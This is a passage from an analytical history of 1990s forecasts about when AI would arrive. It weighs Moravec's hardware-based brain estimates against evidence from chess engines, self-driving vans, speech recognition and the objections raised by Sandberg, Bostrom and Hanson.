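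Grace (2013), in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, used historical rating lists to try to separate the contributions of hardware and software. She found that chess programs had improved by about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and that the evidence was consistent with hardware accounting for about half. She called the estimates of hardware's share "very noisy". In 2008, for example, a Swedish rating list moved to computers with processors twice as fast, four times as many processor cores and a 64-bit operating system, and ratings rose by 120 points on average. After subtracting what the extra cores and the new system should have contributed, Grace had between 0 and 30 points left for the doubling of processor speed. Chess programmers' own rule of thumb was 60. If speed doubled every eighteen months, faster processors would account for 40 of the 50 points a year by the rule of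 thumb, and between 0 and 20 by Grace's estimate.

Grace also had evidence against the most extreme hardware view. Levy and his co-author Monty Newborn had argued that each extra ply from faster hardware between 1978 and 1989 added 200 points, which would leave almost no room for better software in those years. She thought this implausible. When testers ran two versions of the program Rybka on equal hardware, the newer one was about 200 points stronger than the version that had led the field in 2006.

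Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared computing power with performance in chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. (Neil Thompson, of MIT, is not the Ken Thompson who built Belle.) They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement, depending on the field, and that it had to grow exponentially to give linear gains. The second finding agrees with the self-play experiments. The percentages are harder to interpret as shares of credit, because computers and programs improved over the same years and a statistical comparison can easily attribute some of the gains from software to hardware.

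### Running new programs on old machines

A more direct test is to run newer software on older hardware. In *Measuring hardware overhang*, the blogger hippke found that Stockfish 8, a leading free program from 2016, needed only a 486-DX4-100, a personal computer processor on sale in 1994, to play at Kasparov's level. Hippke estimated that the software improvement over older programs was equivalent to about a hundredfold increase in computing power, or ten years of hardware progress.

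The gap with Deep Blue is much larger. A 486 executes at most about one instruction per clock cycle, so a 100 MHz model reaches at most about 100 MIPS. By Moravec's conversion, Deep Blue had 3 million MIPS. If hippke is right, a 486 could have run a program of world-champion strength three years before Deep Blue's victory, with about 1/30,000 of Deep Blue's computing power, had anyone known how to write it. This makes McCarthy's claim that old computers were fast enough look much more plausible for chess than the history of Deep Blue suggests.

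The test was indirect, because hippke had Stockfish play itself on a modern computer with less and less thinking time, then used published benchmarks to match its speed to old machines. The result is also a sum of dozens of small rating differences, so their errors accumulate. In a second version of the test, halving the computing power lowered Stockfish's rating by about 14 points at the fast end but by hundreds at the slow end, so a small mistake in matching speeds to years could shift the result noticeably.

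Better software also outweighed faster hardware in tests that gave the older program the faster machine. Regan reports a 2014 test in which a then-current program on a smartphone soundly beat a program from ten years earlier running on hardware fifty times faster.

Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, raised a deeper problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*. Programmers write for the computers they have, so some of what looks like better software may be software that suits bigger machines. In that case, no single division of the credit between hardware and software is correct. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old program rates 2500 on an old machine and 2900 on a new one, while a new program rates 3000 on the old machine and 3500 on the new one. Someone who upgrades the machine first will credit hardware with 400 of the 1,000 points, while someone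 who upgrades the program first will credit it with 500. Some evidence of this effect comes from hippke, who found that chess programs using neural networks lose more strength on slow hardware than traditional ones do.

Christiano also pointed out that chess programmers had used large computers to produce some of the knowledge in their programs. Regan notes that programmers now set the weights in evaluation functions by massive testing. Stockfish needs so little computing power that it can run on a 486, but nobody in 1994 had the computing power for the experiments that went into developing it. A Moravec supporter can reasonably argue that part of the gain credited to software came from the hardware used to develop it.

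### Why chess could use the power

Chess programmers had a method that improves with computer speed before they had fast computers. Shannon's procedure would play perfectly on an unlimited computer. On a limited one, it plays better the further ahead it searches, so a faster machine improves its play. McCarthy complained in 1976 that nobody could name such a procedure for most AI problems.

The self-play results allow a rough guess at how well Deep Blue's hardware would have played using Shannon's method alone. Without alpha-beta, it would have searched just under seven plies. By Grace's account, Belle's rating at about seven plies in Thompson's experiments was around 2000, which is the level of a strong club player and about 800 points below Kasparov. Those 800 points had to come from ideas that made the search more efficient and from knowledge about which positions are good.

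The finished method also did not transfer to other problems. Duch, who had objected to Moravec's emphasis on speed, wrote that the right structure for a program was relatively simple in chess, much more complex in Go, and more complex still in everyday thinking. Twenty years after Deep Blue, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) still described the champion chess programs as highly tuned to chess and impossible to apply to other problems without significant human effort.

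Chess supports one part of the trial argument, because faster machines helped people find better chess programs as well as run them. A programmer who changes a chess program can test the change by playing the new version against the old one and counting the points, but Heinz estimated that a reliable comparison needs at least 1,000 games. At three minutes a move and about 66 moves by each side, a game takes six and a half hours, and 1,000 games would take one computer nine months. A computer a thousand times faster could play the same games to the same depth in an afternoon. This method works because a chess game ends in a clear score that a machine can record by itself. Researchers working on common sense or conversation in the 1990s had no comparable test.

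## 1988 to 1998: The brain estimate and the evidence from vision, speech and robots

Moravec worked in robotics, where programs have to make sense of camera pictures and unreliable sensors rather than the 64 squares and exact rules of chess. Most of his evidence in the 1990s came from programs that see, read, listen and drive. He used them to show how much computing power each ability had needed so far. He also compared robot vision with the human eye to estimate the computing power needed to do the work of a whole brain.

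### A ladder of vision tasks

In the 1998 paper, Moravec listed what thirty years of computer vision had shown to be possible at different computing speeds, each ten times the one before.

| Speed | What a vision program can do in real time |
|---|---|
| 1 MIPS | Follow a white line, or a white spot on a mottled background |
| 10 MIPS | Follow complex grey patches, as smart bombs, cruise missiles and early self-driving vans did |
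| 100 MIPS | Follow moderately unpredictable things such as roads |
| 1,000 MIPS | Keep a rough three-dimensional picture of the surroundings |
| 10,000 MIPS | Find three-dimensional objects in clutter |

Moravec calculated the top figure, 10,000 MIPS, by scaling up from bin-picking programs that took about an hour at 10 MIPS. No robot of the time carried a computer that fast. The arithmetic is sound for running the same program faster, but a better program would change the figure.

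In the 1980s Moravec's laboratory began to map a robot's surroundings by dividing them into a grid and adding up the evidence that each cell was empty or occupied. According to *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (Moravec, 2000), this worked well in two dimensions, but for years three-dimensional maps seemed to need too much computing. In 1992 the laboratory found "economies of scale and other tricks" that cut the computation required a hundredfold. A 1,000-MIPS computer could then process more than one camera view a second, enough for slow travel indoors. Without those tricks the same task would have needed 100,000 MIPS, which would put it above bin-picking on the ladder.

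The ladder also has a problem as evidence that hardware sets the pace. Vision researchers, like chess programmers, wrote for the computers they had, which ran at about 1 MIPS in 1970 and 100 MIPS or more in 1997. A list of achievements in order of date will therefore also be in order of computer speed, even if most of the progress came from better ideas. Running a new program on an old computer, as hippke did for chess, helps separate the effect of better ideas from that of faster hardware. For vision, the closest thing to such a test comes from self-driving vans.

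### The Navlab drives and a German van

Moravec's example for 100 MIPS was Navlab, a series of self-driving vehicles at Carnegie Mellon. The vehicles were still slow in 1990. *Annotated Maps for Autonomous Land Vehicles*, a chapter in the project's August 1990 annual report, describes a trip between two suburban houses. The map covered about 0.7 km of road and two T-junctions. A neural network steered the vehicle at up to 3 metres a second, or about 11 km/h. At junctions the vehicle slowed to half a metre a second and relied on its stored map.

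Five years later, Dean Pomerleau and Todd Jochem rode from Pittsburgh to San Diego in Navlab 5, a Pontiac minivan that steered itself for 2,797 of the 2,849 miles. Jochem recalls in *Back to the Future* (Crowe, 2015) that they built the system in about four months for under $20,000. The van had one computer, equivalent to a 486DX2. Intel's fastest chip of that type ran at 66 MHz and executed at most about one instruction per cycle, so the computer delivered no more than about 66 MIPS. On a scale with tenfold steps, that is close to 100 MIPS.

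The researchers worked the van's throttle and brake themselves, according to the Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *Navlab 5*, so the computer handled only the steering. The steering program, RALPH, was new. By late 1994 Pomerleau had improved its predecessor, ALVINN, his neural network for following lanes, about as much as he could. He then had an idea while driving through the Rocky Mountains in a snowstorm, dropped ALVINN, and had written RALPH by spring 1995. In an anniversary article from Carnegie Mellon University, he recalled that people in the project then expected fully autonomous driving in ten to twenty years.

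An earlier Navlab vehicle had carried a computer with a much higher peak speed. *The Warp machine on Navlab* (Crisman and Webb, 1991) describes programs for stereo vision and road following that ran on Warp, a parallel machine with a peak rate of 100 million arithmetic operations a second. Despite this speed, the vehicle did not drive across the country. Moravec explained such cases to Hanson by saying that special-purpose vision computers took about five years to become usable, and that by then ordinary computers offered the same power for less money.

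Ernst Dickmanns and his colleagues at the military university in Munich had built a van that followed roads at high speed with far less computing power. They describe the five-ton van in the 1992 proceedings *XVIIth ISPRS Congress (Part B5)*. In 1987 it reached its top speed of 96 km/h on an empty Autobahn. It carried one personal computer with an 80286 processor and a vision system made of 8086 boards. An 80286 executed one or two million instructions a second and an 8086 less than one million, so the van's computers together probably ran at nearer 10 MIPS than 100.

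The group credited its models of the road and of the van's motion. Dyna-Vision's *Road recognition and vehicle guidance* explains that the program described the stretch of road ahead with a few numbers, such as how sharply it curved, and kept correcting them as the van moved, so it did not have to work out the whole scene again from each picture. Competitors who used more static methods were at least ten times slower.

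Faster processors still helped. With 80386 boards, the van recognised roads much more reliably when trees cast shadows across them. In November 1995, after processors ten times as powerful became available, the group sent a newer vehicle, VaMP, from Munich to Odense in Denmark. Dyna-Vision's *Long distance drive VaMP 1995* reports more than 1,600 km of automatic driving, with the computers controlling both speed and steering, and a top speed of 180 km/h. The longest uninterrupted stretch was about 160 km.

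The German results suggest that a good model of the task could reduce the computing power needed by roughly a factor of ten, which is one step on Moravec's ladder, and that extra power made the model more dependable once it existed. A hardware optimist can accept both points, but then the 100 MIPS figure for road following applies to one family of programs, not to the task itself.

### Reading print and recognising speech

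Programs that read print followed a similar path in Moravec's account. Good ones appeared at the end of the 1980s, as widely available computers reached 10 MIPS. They recognised letters by their parts, using hand-built detectors. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, some programs could learn an unusual typeface from examples, and the newest relied entirely on such learning. He thought handwriting readers, such as those in post offices and in Apple's Newton handheld computer, had developed in the same way.

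His example from speech was Sphinx II, which Raj Reddy's group at Carnegie Mellon demonstrated in 1992. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. The program had a vocabulary of several thousand words and could transcribe continuous speech from any English speaker. It used hidden Markov models, which are tables of how likely one sound is to follow another and how likely each sound is to produce a given signal. With these, it searched for the sequence of words most likely to have produced the recording.

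Huang, Alleva and colleagues (1993) report in *An Overview of the SPHINX-II Speech Recognition System* that Sphinx II got 5% of words wrong on a 5,000-word task, the lowest error rate in tests that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held in November 1992. The test used 330 utterances from eight new speakers.

Huang and colleagues attributed the improvement to data and better models. Their program had learned from about 7,200 spoken sentences by 84 people and from 45 million words of Wall Street Journal text. A fuller description of the sound signal cut errors by more than 25% compared with the original Sphinx, and pooling data from similar sounds cut them by 35%. They discussed computing power mainly as a constraint on the search for the best word sequence, which they split into three passes to keep it manageable.

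These gains depended partly on hardware, because bigger models and more data take more computing. But the published results do not show how the original Sphinx would have performed on the newer machine, or how much accuracy Sphinx II would have lost on a slower one. Moravec's example therefore shows that good speech recognition arrived on machines of roughly 100 MIPS, but not that a lack of computing power had delayed it until then.

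### Why learning replaced hand-coding

Moravec noticed that the kind of program that worked best changed as computers got faster. At 1 MIPS, people had to craft programs by hand to get the most out of every instruction. At 100 MIPS, a program could compare its input with a wide range of hypotheses. This required many adjustable settings, which learning procedures chose better than overworked programmers could. Hand-coded robot programs had used a few hundred thousand bytes of memory, but by the late 1990s programs used tens of millions, and most of their content came from examples.

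This remark is relevant to the software bottleneck objection. If people have to write every line, a computer a hundred times faster doesn't help them write a program a hundred times longer. But if a program learns, the computer fills in most of the detail, and a faster computer can produce a more capable program from the same learning method. People still have to invent the method and collect the examples. According to Moravec, Reddy's group recruited thousands of volunteers at Carnegie Mellon to record speech.

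Navlab did not fit the pattern neatly. Pomerleau abandoned a program that learned to steer, partly because of limits on how fast he could train it. Moravec had no special faith in neural networks. In *The Universal Robot* (Moravec, 1991), he listed them with expert systems and fuzzy logic among the fads of the 1980s, which had all produced simple demonstrations and then stalled on real problems. He expected computing power to make learning more important, but did not pick a particular method.

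### The Robbins conjecture

Moravec also had an example from pure reasoning, where McCarthy thought computers were already fast enough. It concerned Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". In 1933 the mathematician E. V. Huntington gave three equations from which all of it follows. Two of them say that the order and grouping of terms don't matter. Herbert Robbins conjectured soon afterwards that a simpler equation could replace the third:

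n(n(x + y) + n(x + n(y))) = x

Here + stands for "or" and n for "not". Neither man could prove it, and the logician Alfred Tarski and his students later worked on it. On 10 October 1996 EQP, a program at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, found a proof. McCune (1996), in *Robbins Algebras Are Boolean*, says the successful search took about eight days on an RS/6000 processor and used about 30 megabytes of memory. Moravec gives the time as five weeks on a 50-MIPS computer.

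The extra power clearly mattered, because eight days of computing at 50 MIPS would have taken 400 days on a 1-MIPS machine. Such a machine would also have had far too little memory, by Moravec's rule of thumb that computers have about one megabyte per MIPS.

But mathematicians had already proved part of the result. In the early 1980s Steve Winker, who used theorem-proving programs to get ideas, proved by hand that a Robbins algebra is Boolean if it meets either of two conditions. EQP then proved that every Robbins algebra meets the second. It was built to treat x + y and y + x as the same expression, so it didn't have to search through rearrangements of the same terms. Faster hardware made this last step possible once people had found what to search for.

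### From the retina to the whole brain

The ladder ends well below human ability, so Moravec needed another way to estimate how much further computers had to go. In 1976 he had guessed how hard the visual cortex works. In the 1980s he turned to the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because scientists understood what it does and robot programs could do something similar. The 1998 version goes like this:

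1. The retina sends signals down about a million nerve fibres. Each one reports an edge or a movement in its own small patch of the image, so one image takes a million detections.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for one such detection, or 100 million instructions for the whole image.
3. The retina handles about ten images a second, so matching it takes 1 billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS.
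4. The brain has a volume of 1,500 cubic centimetres, about 100,000 times that of the retina. Matching the whole brain therefore takes 1,000 × 100,000 = 100 million MIPS.

The calculation measures what nerve tissue achieves, regardless of what happens inside the cells. This gave Moravec a good answer to Paul Hughes, a commenter who thought that structures inside each neuron might raise the requirement at least a hundredfold. If those structures contribute to what the retina does, the 1,000 MIPS already includes their contribution, unless the retina produces results that nobody has noticed.

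Step 4 is much weaker than the others. It assumes that a cubic millimetre of brain does as much useful computing as a cubic millimetre of retina, although nobody knew how to write a program that did the work of most other parts of the brain. Moravec called this step "a risky extrapolation" in 2000.

The factor of 100,000 is rough, even by his own measurements. The largest retina that fits his 1998 description is a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, which would make the brain 30,000 times as large. In 2000 he described the retina's circuitry as a patch two centimetres wide and a tenth of a millimetre thick. If the patch is round, the brain is nearly 50,000 times as large. These differences matter less than the uncertainty about whether the retina is typical of the brain.

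Moravec estimated memory separately. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses (connections between neurons) stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. This matches his rule of one megabyte per MIPS, although he assumed one byte per synapse for convenience.

### Sandberg's objections and Bostrom's range

Anders Sandberg, a Swedish neuroscience researcher, questioned step 4 in the journal's exchange with Hanson and others. He thought it was better to compare numbers of neurons than volumes. The brain has between 100 billion and a trillion neurons and the retina has 100 million, so the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Sandberg wrote that Moravec's estimate might therefore be too small, but this seems to be a slip, because a smaller ratio gives a smaller estimate, between 1 million and 10 million MIPS.

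He also doubted that the retina was representative. It is highly optimised, and it has to be flat to do its job. The cortex is a dense three-dimensional network, which might compute much more in the same space. He offered a rough estimate based on the cortex itself:

1. The cortex has about 30 billion cells, grouped in columns of around 100, which makes roughly 100 million (10^8) columns.
2. If each column connects to 1% of the others, there are about 10^14 links.
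3. At 100 signals a second, the links carry 10^16 signals a second.
4. If a computer needs one instruction for each signal, it has to run at 10 billion MIPS, 100 times Moravec's figure.

Moravec replied that evolution can make two small neurons as easily as one twice as large, with the same materials and energy, so he expected it to maximize computing per unit of volume rather than per neuron. He granted that the retina might be atypical, but said the error could go either way. Evolution may have packed more computing into the retina than into average brain tissue, because vision is so important and the retina has to be so thin. But the rest of the brain doesn't have to be transparent, so evolution may have found better designs there. He rejected counts of signals altogether, because the same number of signals can do very different amounts of useful work.

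These are reasonable arguments, but Moravec had used both of the methods he was now rejecting. His estimates in the 1970s included counts of switching events. Moravec recalled in 2004 that for *Mind Children* he had scaled up from the retina by number of neurons and got 10 trillion operations a second, or 10 million MIPS. Scaling by volume instead multiplied the estimate by ten.

Bostrom gave a range of 10^14 to 10^17 operations per second (100 million to 100 billion MIPS). The lower end is Moravec's figure. For the upper end, Bostrom multiplied 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10^17, which he rounded to 10^17.

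The upper end of the range applies if a computer has to simulate every neuron separately and nothing the brain does is redundant. The lower end, like Moravec's estimate, relies on efficient replacements for groups of a thousand neurons. Bostrom thought the brain was very redundant, and he saw no reason why the retina should be more so than the cortex. If anything, he expected the cortex to be more redundant, since evolution had probably refined a simple task like finding edges more thoroughly than higher thought.

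The lower figure therefore depends on more knowledge. Bostrom pointed out that if people can discover those efficient replacements only after building a whole artificial brain, the savings will come too late for the first one.

### Does Deep Blue support the estimate?

Moravec thought chess confirmed his estimate of 100 million MIPS for the brain. Deep Blue's chess chips did the work of a 3-million-MIPS computer, about one-thirtieth of that figure, and the machine played about as well as Kasparov. In the book version, Moravec found it plausible that Kasparov, "but hardly anyone else", could apply his brain to chess with an efficiency of 1/30, meaning that Kasparov could play as well as a computer with a thirtieth of his brain's power.

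This is very weak support, because Moravec had no independent measurement of Kasparov's efficiency. He divided one number by the other and judged the answer plausible. Other estimates of the brain's power give different figures for that efficiency.

| Estimate of the brain's power | Where it comes from | Efficiency Kasparov would need |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million MIPS | Low end of Sandberg's neuron comparison | 3, which is impossible |
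| 10 million MIPS | Moravec's estimate in *Mind Children* | about 1/3 |
| 100 million MIPS | Moravec's 1998 estimate | about 1/30 |
| 10 billion MIPS | Sandberg's estimate from the cortex | about 1/3,000 |
| 100 billion MIPS | Upper end of Bostrom's range | about 1/30,000 |

Anyone who held one of the last four estimates could have called the resulting fraction plausible. Moravec himself put people's ability at general-purpose calculation below a millionth of a MIPS, which for a brain capable of 100 million MIPS is an efficiency of less than one part in 100 trillion. Chess is also a recent and unnatural activity, and the argument gives no way to determine where the brain's efficiency at chess should fall between its efficiency at seeing and at long division.

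The comparison rules out estimates below 3 million MIPS, such as the one in the table's first row, only if Deep Blue used as little computing power as possible to play at its level. If hippke is right that a 100-MIPS personal computer could have matched Kasparov with better software, the same reasoning gives an efficiency of one in a million and rules out almost no estimates.

### The one-MIPS plateau

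By the late 1990s AI had existed for about forty years, and Moravec admitted that its computers had barely matched insects. Many researchers concluded that human-level AI was centuries away. They doubted that more hardware was the answer, because computers had become 100,000 times more powerful between 1960 and 1990 and AI had gained little.

Moravec replied that AI researchers had never received that increase. His history of their machines follows, with prices from the paper and the book.

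| Period | Typical machine | Approximate price | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950s | IBM 704 | As much as a 1990s supercomputer | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1960s | PDP-1 and PDP-6 | A few million dollars | A good fraction of 1 MIPS |
| 1970s | PDP-10 | $1 million | Just under 1 MIPS |
| Early 1980s | VAX | $100,000 | 1 MIPS |
| Later 1980s | Sun-3 workstation | $10,000 | About 1 MIPS |
| 1990 | Low-end personal computer | $1,000 | 1 MIPS |

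The money available for each machine fell about as fast as the price of computing. In the 1950s a few AI centres had the largest computers of the day. After the Soviet Union launched the Sputnik satellite in 1957, the US government kept funding AI as a precaution, but only enough to buy medium-sized machines. Military funding shrank as the Vietnam War ended, and laboratories made do with ageing PDP-10s for most of the 1970s. Funding improved in the early 1980s, but many more groups shared it. Researchers then moved to their own workstations, which were no faster but spared them the delays of sharing a computer.

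By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost so little that there was no reason to buy a cheaper one. Researchers kept spending about as much per machine and got more power each year. The typical program had 30 MIPS available by 1994 and 500 MIPS by 1998, according to the paper. The book gives lower figures for personal computers, 30 MIPS in 1995 and just over 100 in 1997.

If this history is right, the failures of 1960 to 1990 are evidence for the hardware optimists. Under their theory, a field stuck at 1 MIPS should make little progress, then advance when its computers get faster. Moravec wrote that in the 1980s mobile robots could not reliably cross a room. Within a few years of the plateau's end, machines started to read text, recognise speech and steer across continents. This is better evidence than a steady rise in both computing power and AI ability would be, because AI seemed to start improving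 when computing power did.

The plateau was less flat than the table suggests. In 1976 McCarthy treated the KL-10 as five times as fast as the older PDP-10, though Moravec puts both near 1 MIPS. Print-reading systems were using 10 MIPS at the end of the 1980s. Hanson asked whether progress was supposed to depend on the typical researcher's computer or on the best one anybody had, and mentioned the Connection Machine, a computer with thousands of small processors that some AI laboratories owned before 1990.

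Moravec answered that in 1992 he had tried half a dozen ways of running his mapping program on a Connection Machine with 4,096 processors. The processors spent so long passing data to one another that he never got more than about 40 MIPS out of it, while the workstation on his desk gave 20. He said other users had the same trouble and the machines stood mostly idle. His answer deals with the Connection Machine fairly well, but it also shows that "power available" depends on whether people know how to program the machine, which is partly a software problem.

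Progress during the plateau is harder for Moravec to explain. By his own account, Stanford's robot cart could only follow white lines around 1970. By 1980, with a slightly faster computer and a more complex program, it could cross an obstacle course, though it took five hours to cover 30 metres. The Munich van followed the Autobahn in 1987. The hardware had hardly changed, so much of this progress came from better programs.

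Computing power was not the only thing that grew after 1990. Speech researchers also had better statistical models and much more data, such as the 45 million words of newspaper text used for Sphinx II. DARPA was funding new speech databases and running common tests, which let groups see whose methods worked. Any of these could have produced a burst of progress around the same time. More money is an unlikely explanation for Navlab 5, whose team sold T-shirts to help fund its trip, but a new steering program is a likely one. Moravec was comparing about eight years of rising computing power with thirty years in which it had stayed flat, and as Hanson objected, his examples came from fields that researchers already thought were short of computing power.

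So the plateau defeats the simple argument that decades of faster computers had failed to help AI, but it doesn't establish the short-lag claim.

### The forecast for the 2020s

Moravec took the date of hardware parity from a chart of how much computing power $1,000 would buy. The chart, in *Faster than exponential growth in computing power* (Moravec, 1998), covers 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. Computing power per dollar rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980. The doubling time then shortened from two years to eighteen months in the 1980s and to about a year in the late 1990s.

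A personal computer of 1997 had about 100 MIPS, a millionth of Moravec's estimate for the brain. Computers would need twenty doublings to match it, which would take until 2017 if each doubling took a year, 2027 if each took eighteen months, and 2037 if each took two years. Moravec predicted cheap machines of sufficient power in the 2020s, which allowed for some slowing from the peak pace of the late 1990s.

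Moravec knew that many engineers expected progress in chips to slow a great deal. In 1996, scientific magazines and newspapers had warned that it might end within a decade, both because electrons would leak out of parts as they shrank and because the cost of a factory was approaching a billion dollars. Moravec answered that engineers had given similar warnings in the mid-1970s, when laboratories already had the solutions. He thought existing techniques would last another ten years, and that components based on quantum effects would then take over.

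Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power had risen tenfold since *Mind Children*, but his date for a $1,000 machine to match it stayed at about 2030. In 2004 he explained that computing costs had fallen faster than he had assumed, which made up for the higher target. Errors in the brain estimate change the forecast fairly little as long as computing prices keep halving. If Bostrom's upper figure were right, computers would need to be a thousand times more powerful still, or ten more doublings, which would delay hardware parity by ten to twenty years.

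Moravec expected robots to become useful before they had the full 100 million MIPS. In 2000 he predicted that the first general-purpose robots would appear in about 2010, with 5,000 MIPS and the abilities of a lizard. A second generation, with 100,000 MIPS, would learn from rewards as a mouse does. A third, with 5 million MIPS, would rehearse tasks in a simulated world, as he thought monkeys could. In 1991 he had predicted those two later generations for the 2010s and 2020s, and robots that could reason like people for the 2030s.

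## 1993 to 1998: Why cheap machines were expected to speed up the search for programs

Moravec's forecast for the 2020s was about hardware. To forecast AI as well, he had to expect people to find the right programs at about the same time. He expected this because cheap computers would let more people test more ideas, as his own robot programs illustrate.

### How a faster computer shortens a trial

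The vision programs that took an hour at 10 MIPS needed about 36 billion instructions per run. A 1,000-MIPS computer executes them in 36 seconds. In an eight-hour day, the slower machine can finish eight runs and the faster one 800.

However, no programmer can think of 800 changes in a day. If someone spends ten minutes between runs checking the result and editing the program, each trial takes 70 minutes at 10 MIPS and just under 11 minutes at 1,000 MIPS. That makes about seven trials a day on the slower machine and 45 on the faster one, so a hundredfold increase in speed gives between six and seven times as many trials. Another tenfold increase, to 10,000 MIPS, adds only two or three more, because the programmer's ten minutes already make up most of each trial.

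Moravec partly got around this limit by having the computer evaluate the results. *Robot Spatial Perception by Stereoscopic Vision and 3D Evidence Grids* (Moravec 1996) describes a program that built a three-dimensional map of an office from twenty pairs of pictures. The office had a plain grey carpet, which the program could find only by matching faint smudges, so the number of floor cells in the map was a sensitive test of its matching. Normally it found about 11,000. When Moravec stopped correcting for differences in brightness between the two pictures in each pair, the count fell to about 4,000. When he kept the correction but stored the brightness averages less precisely, the count fell to 7,000.

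By his timings, mapping the whole office took 38 to 74 seconds on a 100-MIPS workstation. Each test would have taken one to two hours on a 1-MIPS computer with enough memory.

Another of his programs repeated the mapping with different settings to find the ones that gave the best map. Because nobody has to think between runs, the computer can work day and night, which makes hundreds of trials practical. But it only adjusts numbers already in the program, such as how much weight to give a doubtful match. A person still has to think of new methods and a way to score them.

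Spare computing power also saves programmers from optimizing bad ideas. Moravec sent DARPA a Carnegie Mellon University proposal, *Robust Navigation by Probabilistic Volumetric Sensing*, for work starting in May 1999. He expected a commercial navigation system to run on 1,000 MIPS, but he wanted about 3,000 MIPS in the laboratory by the third year. The extra power would let his team "quickly test and perhaps reject new ideas" before making them efficient.

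The hundredfold speed-up of his mapping program in 1992 came about differently. Moravec had begun a sabbatical at Thinking Machines, the maker of the Connection Machine, expecting to need one of its supercomputers, but after seven months of programming a workstation was enough. The factors he gives account for the whole gain:

- About 10 came from noticing that a sensor reading is symmetrical around the line of sight, so a flat pattern can stand in for a solid one.
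- Another 4 came from updating only the cone-shaped part of the map that the reading affects.
- The last 2.5 came free with an improved compiler.

Computers were improving at a rate that would have taken almost seven years to deliver a hundredfold gain in hardware performance. Moravec got most of that gain by thinking about geometry, which is evidence against the idea that progress had to wait for hardware. But the faster program had the same effect as a faster computer, since it made the one-minute tests of 1996 possible.

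### Vinge's delay after hardware parity

Vinge also held the trial-and-error view, but he expected the search to last until well after hardware had matched the brain's power. In *Technological Singularity*, a version of his NASA symposium paper, Vinge (1993) did not say how much more powerful than a brain the hardware would have to be, but a simple calculation gives a rough estimate.

Take again the invented search of a thousand trials, each lasting a year on a computer at hardware parity, and suppose that one laboratory has to run them one after another. If the laboratory keeps replacing its computer with the newest one at the same price, and speed doubles every eighteen months, the number of trials finished *t* years after parity is

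(1.5 / ln 2) × (2^(*t*/1.5) − 1).

This reaches a thousand after about thirteen years, when the computer is roughly 460 times as powerful as a brain. It reaches a million after twenty-eight years.

Being wrong by a factor of a thousand about the number of trials therefore moves the date by only fifteen years, so the hardware optimists don't need to know precisely how hard the search is. Shulman and Sandberg (2010), in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*, credit Vinge, Moravec and the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff with versions of the argument that the software would probably follow within two decades of cheap human-level processing.

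The calculation assumes that computers keep improving after parity and that only computing time limits how fast the search goes. If each trial also takes a person a week of thought, a thousand trials in a row take nineteen years, however fast the computer is.

The date of hardware parity was at least as uncertain. In August 1992 Thinking Machines held a workshop called "How We Will Build a Machine That Thinks". Vinge reports that most participants agreed with Moravec that parity was ten to forty years away. A few thought the largest computers were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Others suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believed, which could leave computers short by a factor of ten billion. If computing power doubles every eighteen months, closing a gap of a thousand takes fifteen years and closing a gap of ten billion takes fifty.

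### Bostrom's plan to program less

Bostrom hoped to reduce how much of the program people had to find. He preferred a machine that would learn as a child does, from adults and from objects around it. People would then have to supply only the learning rules, a starting structure for the network, and sights and sounds, which cameras and microphones could already provide. *When Machines Outsmart Humans* (Bostrom, 2000) describes the finished product as a system with a toddler's ability to learn, which people would still have to educate. Bostrom's example of what to avoid was CYC, a project whose staff had spent more than a decade typing in facts and rules of thumb.

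Bostrom thought the brain might use as few as two or three learning rules, but he admitted that nobody had the right ones yet. Engineers usually trained neural networks by backpropagation, which compares their output with the correct answer and adjusts the connections to reduce the error. Bostrom wrote that this worked for networks of up to a few thousand neurons, but that training time rose dramatically beyond that. He added that in most real situations nobody could supply the correct answers. Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together, doesn't need correct answers, but nobody had shown that it could produce everything a brain learns to do.

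Bostrom worried more about the brain's starting structure. If evolution had wired in each human ability separately, people would have to discover and copy an enormous design. He cited several experiments suggesting that it had not. When researchers redirected signals from the eyes of newborn ferrets to the part of the cortex that normally handles hearing, that part became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. Bostrom concluded that the cortex starts out as a fairly general learning device and that most of its specialised parts develop through experience. Older parts of the brain are less flexible. People who have lost the hippocampus, for example, can no longer learn new facts, and no other region takes over.

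This is decent evidence that the missing program might be short. It is much weaker evidence that anybody would find it soon, since short programs can be very hard to discover. Bostrom dated the discovery of the basic principles to about 2012, based on what he called "a wild guess" of fifteen years. He supported the guess by pointing out that computational neuroscience had hardly existed fifteen years earlier, but the fact that a young field can grow quickly doesn't show how much work remains.

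Cheap computers matter less in Bostrom's account than in Moravec's. They help neuroscientists run simulations, which Bostrom listed among several new tools. Apart from that, he predicted a short lag between hardware and software because two separate forecasts happened to agree. Using Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power, he expected the best supercomputers to be powerful enough between 2004 and 2008, and AI researchers to have similar machines within another decade. He expected the neuroscience to be ready by then. If the neuroscience took fifty years instead, cheaper computers would shorten the wait only to the extent that simulations sped up the research.

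### Hanson asks whose computer matters

Hanson began his exchange with Moravec on 18 March 1998 by asking whether the pace of AI progress depended on the typical computer in the field or the largest one. If it depended on the largest, Moravec had to show how large that machine had been between 1960 and 1990. If it depended on the typical computer, Hanson thought the field could easily speed up AI by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing the rest.

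Moravec replied with an estimate that taking the computers from 99% of AI sites and giving them to the other 1% would leave each remaining site with a hundred times as much hardware, an advantage of about seven years. He thought the political fallout would reduce funding by 90%. Hanson replied that the remaining researchers would still be better equipped than before. A tenth of the money divided among a hundredth of the researchers gives each ten times as much, which at one doubling a year is an advantage of more than three years. He asked whether Moravec would endorse even that.

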